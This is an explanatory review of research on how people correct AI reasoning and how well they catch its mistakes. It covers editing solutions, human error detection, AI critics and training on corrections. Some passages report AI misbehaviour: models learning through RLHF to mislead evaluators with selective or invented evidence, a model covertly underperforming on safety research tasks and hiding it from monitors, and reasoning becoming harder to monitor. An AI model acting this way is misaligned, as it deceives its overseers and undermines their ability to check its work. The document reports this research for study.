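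To check that QAgent was realistic, the researchers compared it with university students on 200 difficult problems that the model had got wrong. After up to four rounds, the students' corrections had led to 172 right answers and QAgent's to 150. This suggests that the program doesn't exaggerate what capable people can do. But QAgent's running totals were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems by how many rounds QAgent had needed. If so, the similar totals are weak evidence that people and the program succeed on the same problems. The researchers also counted a question as solved if the answer was right in either of two runs, which raises the scores in the STEM20K table.

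Deep Interaction had another advantage that has little to do with editing. It started again from a short, clean prompt, while the dialogue method worked from a long conversation that still contained the wrong solution. Removing the clean-up reduced the correction rate by 23%, and removing the reprompter reduced it by 18%, but replacing the editable solution with three rounds of conversation history reduced it by only 11%. Letting a user describe the error in a chat message, which the program then turns into a clean new prompt, might work nearly as well as editing, but this hasn't been tested. For now, a user whose model keeps repeating a mistake can try a simple version by hand, by opening a new conversation and pasting in the question with only the correct steps.

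Automatic rewriting can change what the person meant. In 617 tests, a small reprompter preserved the user's correction 87.2% of the time. The model fixed the error in 89.0% of those cases, but in only 69.6% of the cases where the reprompter distorted the correction. A product that rewrites corrections should probably show users the rewritten correction before sending it.

Incomplete feedback also slowed dialogue. In one geometry problem, the right answer required changing the signs of both coordinates of a point. QAgent mentioned only the y-coordinate in its first message, and the model immediately changed that sign but not the other. When QAgent mentioned the x-coordinate in the next message, the model immediately changed that sign too. The problem took two rounds because the first correction was incomplete.

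All of these results come from models that were old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025. The paper's title refers to large reasoning models, but the baseline models ran without a long thinking mode. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to correct. Removing a wrong line plausibly still works better than arguing with it, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

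### When models resist good corrections

Even excellent feedback doesn't always work. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, generated feedback on what had gone wrong. It was given the right answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tests, a full solution, but a filter hid the final answer from the model being tested.

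With the explanations, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after ten rounds, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Most of the models' improvement came in the first two to four rounds. They then levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback correctly, and on AIME even the best fell 15–25% short.

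The researchers had another model classify the errors that remained after ten rounds with Claude 3.7. That model attributed 62.8–100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and on whether Claude used its thinking mode. Human reviewers checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 96%. However, some of the highest percentages are based on very few errors, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, 28–31% of the remaining errors came from flawed feedback, even though its author could see the right answer. A person without the answer would presumably give flawed feedback more often.

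Jiang and colleagues use the term "feedback resistance" for the models' failures, whether a model rejects feedback or accepts it but can't apply it. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers under unfamiliar rules based on 16 instead of 10, and none exceeded 20% after ten rounds. They may have accepted the feedback but been unable to apply it. Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of resistance. A model that never repeats a rejected answer will get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Yet the models often returned to the same one or two options.

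Models that were more confident in their first answers didn't resist correction more, and neither did models answering questions about better-known subjects. Problems with more steps didn't produce noticeably more resistance either. Different models got stuck on different questions, so when one model keeps making an error after being corrected, giving the question to a second model may be more useful than explaining the error again.

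Making the output more random helped little by itself. It helped more when the researchers also generated 25 answers each time and discarded any the model had already tried, but scores still fell short of the target. A person can get some of the same benefit by listing the rejected answers and asking for a different approach. If they know the right value for a step, they can also write it in. The filter in this experiment prevented that for final answers.

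Reasoning models might also resist corrections because they are good at recovering from bad text. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, models expressed doubt more often immediately after an insertion, then returned to normal within about five sentences. They doubted correct insertions too, though less. One problem asked for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, is 12 less than nine times its original value. The researchers inserted a correct step from another model, which wrote the new number as 500 plus the original. The reasoning model wrote "Wait", tried the idea on the number 23, and accepted it.

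A model that checks insertions in this way could also reject a good correction if the check relies on the misunderstanding that caused the original error. This is an inference, because the experiment couldn't have shown this harm. The model had already solved the problem, so it would still have got the right answer if it had ignored a helpful step. Testing the inference would require inserting correct steps into solutions that were going wrong.

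### When models accept bad corrections

The opposite failure happens when a person changes something that was right and the model accepts the change. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and then rationalise the result, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

A mistaken edit leaves the same kind of text in a solution as a planted error, so experiments with planted errors give the closest measurements of its effect. Silver and colleagues found that planted errors misled Llama 3.3 70B far more than DeepSeek-R1. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, the strongest reasoning models stayed more than 99% accurate through five wrong steps in a row.

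These experiments probably underestimate how often models would follow a person's mistake. The planted errors looked like the model's own writing. A chat message, however, comes from a user whose instructions the model has learned to follow, and Deep Interaction marks each edit as important. Deep Interaction also rewrites the text and removes words such as "check" as filler, which could make a model less likely to question a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewriting a chain in smoother prose, without changing its meaning, cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about half the usual level and reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting wrong steps did.

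In one dialogue printed by Zhou and colleagues, a model gave up a correct rule after a false correction. The question was about two power sources and a graph of voltage against current, on which a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. The model stated this rule correctly but misread which line was steeper. QAgent first repeated the rule and suggested checking the lines. When the model misread them again, QAgent told it that a steeper line means a *lower* resistance, which is false. The model adopted the false rule and kept its misreading, and the two errors cancelled out to give the right answer.

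Making a model more compliant can therefore raise or lower team accuracy. In the bookkeeping formula, compliance raises u, but it also raises h, the chance that a reviewer spoils a right answer. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the right answers they see, and the other rates are as before. If the model accepts every correction instead of half of them, team accuracy rises from about 83% to 87% when the model alone scores 80%, but falls from 96.7% to 96.3% when the model alone scores 97%. So the more accurate a model is, the more it should ask for a reason before changing its answer.

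### When there is no step to edit

Editing also requires steps that a person can see and change, which many commercial products don't offer. Deep Interaction needs less access than some methods because it can edit the solution that a model writes for the user and send the result as an ordinary prompt, so it could work with commercial models such as GPT-4o. But when a reasoning model has worked out its answer in a hidden chain of thought, the solution it shows may leave out the step where the error began.

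Seeing the whole chain of thought may not be enough to correct a model's reasoning, either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that models have to reason in writing on some tasks, but that the written record is incomplete. Models can also solve a growing range of problems without writing anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

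Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. The trend may be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links stronger unwritten reasoning to some changes in model design and to better pre-training, meaning the model predicts text more accurately before any further training. Developers are unlikely to give up better pre-training to keep the reasoning steps visible.

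This research is mainly about catching misbehaviour, but it matters for ordinary correction too. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out steps could certainly solve the pencil problem the same way, and if it simply wrote "30", there would be no 148 to fix. The person could still ask it to write out a solution and then edit that. But the model might produce steps to fit an answer it already had, so editing them might not change the answer. A user can test for this by changing a number in the question and in the matching step. If the final answer stays the same when it should change, the model probably isn't using the edited steps.

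## Whether people can find the mistakes

Every form of correction, including editing a model's steps, depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. In the bookkeeping formula, noticing accounts for most of f, the chance of finding and fixing a fault. The earlier examples used an invented value of 0.6 for f. Several experiments have measured how often people find errors, mostly by planting them in otherwise correct work.

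### Planted errors in short solutions

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues had 125 people each check ten solutions to grade-school math problems and name the wrong step if there was one. The solutions had four to seven steps. People who read them as ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time and took about 65 seconds per question. People who saw the same steps as an interactive graph were right 85.6% of the time and took 58 seconds. Nine out of ten solutions in the pool contained an error, so participants had more reason to suspect a mistake than someone reading a chatbot's answers.

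Other layouts make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people short solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that stated a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the correct solutions. The plan format was nevertheless the most popular.

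Those percentages are rough, because each participant judged each format only once. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, which probably made the errors easier to spot in the later ones. The two studies don't really conflict over structure, since the graph rearranged the same steps, while each of the six formats had its own wording and level of detail. A developer choosing a layout should probably test the options with planted errors instead of asking users which one they like.

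People find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those that contained invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Missing steps were the most common fault in the explanations that models produced naturally, so an average over planted errors may overstate how often people find the mistakes that models make on their own.

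False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, and a person checks 1,000 of its answers at the best rates Lim and colleagues measured. The person would find about 29 of the 30 errors but also object to about 75 correct answers, so nearly three in four objections would be mistaken. At the rates for the plan format, the person would find 17 errors and raise 186 false alarms.

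### Length, time and expertise

Real chains of thought are often far longer than the ones in these experiments. The text readers in the grade-school study took about 12 seconds per step. At that pace, checking the 97-step case mentioned earlier would take them nearly 20 minutes, even if every step were as easy as the ones they checked.

Experienced people with ample time can also miss mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to review AI-written code with planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They still caught substantially fewer bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty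 of some bugs. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices who spent longer looking for flaws in software specifications did worse, perhaps because those who were struggling took longest.

Expertise probably matters most when something is missing from the reasoning, because a reader has to know what should have been there. According to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), undergraduates who judge whether a proof is valid may rely on its format and symbols instead of its logic. By contrast, the human annotators in *Hard2Verify* (2025) noticed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had claimed a general result in an olympiad problem after proving it for only one input. They also noticed that another model's proof left out a necessary case. An AI verifier had missed both mistakes.

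### When training rewards approval

Unlike planted errors, a model's own errors can change in response to the people looking for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the first model for outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve a convincing wrong answer, training can reward whatever made it convincing.

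*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can make a model better at misleading people without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which of two options was right. The training barely changed the model's accuracy, but evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot users' preferences, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

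After training, the model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a separate programming experiment with a ten-minute limit, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a second model for passing the two simplest tests. That model learned to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. The share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose by 18.3 percentage points.

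The exact figures depend heavily on the time limits, because the passages ran to nearly 4,000 words and most people could read only about a fifth of that in three minutes. The models are also old and small. But the mechanism doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training removes the errors that evaluators notice and leaves the ones they don't. The later experiment on moral judgements isolated confident wording as one feature that training could reward. When Park and colleagues added phrases such as "without doubt", people reported fewer errors. They estimated that confident wording would reduce a 50% chance of reporting an error to about 38%.

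Some poor work isn't an honest mistake. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, against about 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. OpenAI also reported that the model didn't disclose that it was doing less, and that monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

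### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that a careful check would have rejected. Sometimes people never check. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, over half of the participants mentioned time pressure as an obstacle, and one said they relied on the AI more because of it. People may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. Among the 800 readers of moral explanations, trust in the AI closely followed agreement with its verdict, and a missing step lowered average trust only from 3.23 to 2.86 on a seven-point scale.

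Researching an AI's answer doesn't necessarily help people find its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people long answers by GPT-4 and let them look for evidence online. People became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Research guidance written by GPT-4 gave no overall advantage. Another experiment had 192 participants and used questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Some participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

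Accepting an answer without checking it can still be sensible. Someone who is right 60% of the time will usually do better by accepting the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time than by trusting their own judgement. But deferring to the model leads to mistakes on the questions where the person knows better, which are also the questions where a human reviewer is most useful.

### Shared evidence

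A person can also think carefully about an AI's advice and still go wrong by counting the same evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of key test results, and so counts them again.

Suppose that before a doctor looks at an X-ray, the chance of a fracture is 50%. Two signs on the X-ray favour a fracture, one by 1.5 to 1 and the other by 2 to 1. The doctor also knows something about the patient that counts against a fracture by 5 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 3 to 5 for a fracture, or a 37.5% chance, so the doctor should say there isn't one.

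If an AI detects only the first sign and the doctor treats its advice as new evidence, the odds of a fracture become 4.5 to 5, which still favours the right decision. A better AI detects both signs, so the doctor counts both twice, gets odds of 9 to 5 and wrongly diagnoses a fracture, even though the AI has supplied no new information.

The same six researchers developed this idea further in the study that MIT publicised in November 2026, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Their model covers decisions with two possible answers. If the person completely ignores the overlap and gives the AI's evidence full weight, the accuracy of the pair is

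Φ((H + A) / √(2(H + A + 2λA)))

Here H and A measure how much evidence the person and the AI have, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person also has. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Working alone, the person has an accuracy of Φ(√(H/2)) and the AI has an accuracy of Φ(√(A/2)). Because λ appears only in the denominator of the fraction, more overlap in evidence always lowers the pair's accuracy.

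With H = 1, the person is right 76.0% of the time without help. If 90% of the AI's evidence is already known to the person, the formula gives these results:

| AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|
| 56% | 75.7% |
| 65% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.1% |
| 77% | 76.9% |

Improving the AI from 56% to 65% makes the pair slightly less accurate. The AI starts to help at about 74%, and from about 77% it does better without the person. An AI that is right 65% of the time is close to the worst case in this example, but even then the pair is only about one percentage point less accurate than the person alone. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, which carries MIT's announcement, suggests that a pair with high overlap does worse than either member alone, but in the formula above the pair always does better than at least one of them.

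The model also assumes complete neglect of the overlap, which the researchers did not observe. They applied the model to an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the data ruled out complete neglect.

The larger problem was that people trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Pairs using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With trust that low, the model predicts that double-counting does harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%.

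The danger may be greater when a reviewer learned a subject from the same sources as the model. Estimated overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Online checks could have the same weakness, since the AI may have learned from the same page that supports its claim. Kong and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training AI systems to supply what people lack instead of what they already know.

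### AI critics

The main remedy for missed errors is an AI critic that points the reviewer to likely faults. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built from a GPT-4 model in 2024, quotes parts of an answer and explains what may be wrong with each. To train it, contractors planted subtle bugs in AI-written code, described them, and ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded good.

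Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The two results are connected, because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug but also more likely to include a false claim.

Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. The contractors with drafts didn't find more real problems than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering its suggestions.

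CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged one of these answers, a second person who read the critique agreed that the problem was serious and rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critiques may not explain the whole difference, because CriticGPT also chose which answers the reviewers with critiques saw.

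Later critics seem to raise fewer false alarms, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison:

- In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 83.2% of them. They considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in a separate test.
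- In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI had flagged in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. The other three proofs were correct, but the AI had compared them with a longer human proof and objected that they left out a case, which the statement didn't require.
- In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best-rated human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate but raised more significant issues.

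These results suggest a division of labour in which the AI proposes faults and a person decides which are real. Some systems try to automate part of that decision too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) separates proposing an error from validating it, so that false objections eliminate fewer good solutions before an expert sees them. But a person who mainly filters an AI's suggestions may overlook what the AI missed. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human supervisors notice.

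### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

A critic can also cause the over-reliance it is meant to prevent. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people reached 71.3%.

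The researchers therefore kept the AI's ratings when it was confident and gave people the other sentences, with different kinds of help. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain.

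Showing people only search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Combining the AI's confident ratings with a majority vote of people who saw this evidence raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the voters had no help.

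Practice may account for part of that two-point difference, because the assisted votes came from a later round. In a third round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. The combined system reached 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered their accuracy. A company that gives its reviewers an AI assistant should therefore keep testing whether it still helps them.

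### What AI help does to a reviewer's skill

Those reviewers improved with practice, but AI help can also leave people with less practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. In the first trial, some people could ask GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, for help with 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% solved and 11% skipped among people who had worked alone throughout.

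The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weaker participants could pass that test with GPT-5's answers. The second trial tested everyone before offering help, and the gap in problems solved shrank. Participants who had received AI help solved 71%, against 77% for the others. They also skipped 10% of problems, against 7%, but that difference was no longer statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance and less persistence after AI help.

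In the second trial, 61% of the people with access to GPT-5 said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference. The comparison group had just practised 11 problems unaided, so some of the gap probably comes from the AI users missing that practice rather than losing ability. The trials tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether the effect lasts.

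Solving fractions is also a different skill from finding someone else's mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, which studied software specifications, comes closer to a reviewer's work. It found that novices spotted fewer flaws with ChatGPT's support than without it, and that those who started with its support learned less from the exercise. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that studying with AI is least likely to build the competence people need to oversee it. If so, people training to review AI work should first do some of that work without AI, though it isn't clear how much they would need to do.

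## Turning corrections into training

When developers train a model on a correction, a few minutes of one person's work may improve many later answers. The benefit depends partly on whose mistakes the person corrected. Researchers worked out why by studying video games and robots, well before today's language models existed.

### Why good examples aren't enough

In imitation learning, an expert performs a task and a program learns to choose the same action as the expert in each situation. Experts rarely get into difficulty, so they give few examples of how to get out of it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained programs to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-perfect planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so a trained program that ended up right against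 an obstacle had no example to copy and often stayed stuck.

The same paper gives a limit on how much harm this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no mistake) and 1 (a mistake). Let ε be the chance that the learner acts differently from the expert in a situation taken from the expert's own runs. The learner's expected total cost is then higher than the expert's by at most

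T²ε

The square appears because one mistake can lead to many others. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path. Once it has left, its training no longer guarantees how well it will act, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. There are T chances to leave the path and, on average, about T/2 steps remaining after each, which gives roughly T²ε/2 mistakes.

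If T is 100 and ε is 0.001, a learner whose mistakes didn't lead to others would average 0.1 mistakes per task, while the limit is 10. On real tasks, the number of mistakes can come fairly close to the limit. In an example Ross and colleagues cite, a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. Their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

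When a language model learns from correct worked solutions, every earlier line in its examples is right, but its own solution may already contain an error such as 14 × 12 = 148.

### Correcting the learner's own runs

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
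3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains the learner again on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, the developer keeps the version that does best in a separate test.

The learner's extra cost is then at most about

uTε_N

plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here ε_N is the lowest average rate of disagreement with the expert that any single version of the learner could have achieved in the situations reached over N rounds. It may be higher than ε, because those situations are more varied than the expert's. The other new symbol, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, the main term is 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

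This near-linear growth requires that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, which keeps u small. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u is about as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of the length. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average performance approaches that of the best single version in hindsight. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and each round needs enough labelled runs.

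In a test on the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person showed a program how to steer on a track with no barriers. When the program only copied the person's laps, it didn't improve with more data because the laps were so alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell off the track after five rounds of about one lap each, and it never fell off after fifteen.

### Robots that people correct during practice

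People find it awkward to label the right action for every moment of a run while a machine is steering, so robotics researchers often let them take over instead. In a method called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it is doing badly. The robot then learns to copy what the person did.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses takeovers differently. Training usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and an operator with a 3D mouse takes over if it gets stuck or is about to reach a position from which it can't recover. A program that examines the camera images gives a reward only when the task is complete. Because the robot learns by reinforcement learning, it uses the operator's actions as evidence about what works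 but can replace them with better ones.

The next table compares the two methods on six of the tasks. The robots trained with HG-DAgger had the same number of practice runs and about as many takeovers.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
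| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the last column is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The imitation methods averaged 49.7% across all twelve individual tasks. In two of those tasks, live corrections were impractical and the comparison robots learned from demonstrations alone. Excluding those two tasks, their average is 54.2%.

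HIL-SERL's advantage over HG-DAgger shows that the training method matters as well as the corrections. A separate test shows that the corrections were essential for some skills but not all. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

The robots needed fewer takeovers as they practised, and eventually none. They learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left them to explore. Repeated long takeovers that ended in success made training unstable, because the robots came to overestimate how promising their situations had been.

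With a large fleet of robots, the operators' attention limits how much they can correct. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested up to 96 robots on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. Training on human demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and human takeovers raised it to 81.0%. In a third stage, the robots learned from their own runs and reached 97.3%, while people only marked each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a run failed, a program looked for successful runs that had passed through a similar situation and trained the shared model more heavily on what the robots had done in those runs.

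On the three hardest tasks, adding more robots to the takeover stage eventually stopped helping or made results worse. The researchers suggest that operators may not have been able to watch them all. The third stage may still have needed human corrections, because it needs successful runs to copy and the takeovers had made those far more common. With only eight robots, the third stage lowered success on two tasks, possibly because the successful runs weren't varied enough.

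### People's labels for reasoning steps

Process supervision uses people's judgments of the individual steps that a language model writes. The best-known early dataset came from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first released in 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and the labellers marked each step as right, wrong or neutral. Training used the labels only up to the first wrong step. This kept the labelling effort similar to that of judging a whole solution, since a person who can't rely on the final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway.

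The researchers used the labels to train a verifier that estimates the chance that each step is right. Multiplying these chances gives a score for the whole solution. If the verifier gave the three lines of the faulty pencil solution chances of 5%, 90% and 95%, the solution would score about 4%. The researchers also trained a second verifier only on whether final answers were right.

To compare the two, the researchers had the model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and took the solution each verifier scored highest. This gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems with the verifier trained on steps and 72.4% with the one trained on final answers. A majority vote among the solutions gave the right answer to 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3% respectively.

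The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The one trained on final answers had about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random. For the other, the researchers had picked many solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of verifier were trained on the same solutions, with the large verifier labelling them in place of people. Labels on steps still gave better results. In this setting, choosing convincing wrong solutions made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions, so choosing carefully what people check helps in training as well as in review.

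Lightman and colleagues used their verifier only to choose among a model's attempts, not to train the model. The labels therefore improved the final answers without making any single attempt more likely to be right. Developers can use such a verifier to reward a model during training, but the model may then learn to write solutions that the verifier scores highly instead of reasoning correctly. Current models solve most problems of this kind in one attempt, so their result is mainly of historical interest.

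### Training on written corrections

A written correction marks a step as wrong, as a label does, and also provides a replacement. In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback* (2024), a study with Amazon researchers, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues tested whether a small number of such corrections could improve a model. Over nearly a month, ten people edited 2,361 model-written answers and their reasoning, chose the type of error in each and described what was wrong. In one case, a model had written that the actor who voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* was still alive. The annotator changed the answer, marked a factual error and identified the step that contained it.

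The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 on this feedback. Its accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible rose from 59.7% to between 68.2% and 75.8%, depending on the training method. On StrategyQA, the yes-or-no test that had also produced many unanimous errors, the best method raised accuracy from 60.4% to 60.8%.

The edited answers seem to account for most of the gain. Leaving out the error types or the descriptions didn't lower accuracy by more than half a point on either test, and slightly raised it on the sports questions. But the baseline was a model without this training, given four examples in its prompt, so the gain could partly come from training on sports questions. A better baseline would have been a model trained on answers that were correct without editing.

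The model also learned to judge answers, but not very well. On further StrategyQA examples, it flagged every wrong answer, up from 9.7% before training, but it accepted only 29.3% of the correct ones, down from 92.0%. Its overall accuracy was 89.5%, not much better than the 85.7% it would have scored by calling every answer wrong. A reviewer who relied on its flags would see nearly all the errors, but also most of the correct answers.

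The theory behind DAgger suggests another weakness. People had corrected answers written by two older models, GPT-J and Flan-T5. Llama 2 probably made different mistakes, so some of the corrections dealt with situations it would rarely reach.

### Automatic corrections

Step-by-step feedback from people is expensive, and researchers have found several substitutes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes automatic step labeling and a newer approach that trains verifiers with formal verification tools. One automatic method has a model finish a solution many times from the same step. If the attempts rarely reach the right answer, the step is probably bad. This method requires a great deal of computing but no human judgment of the steps.

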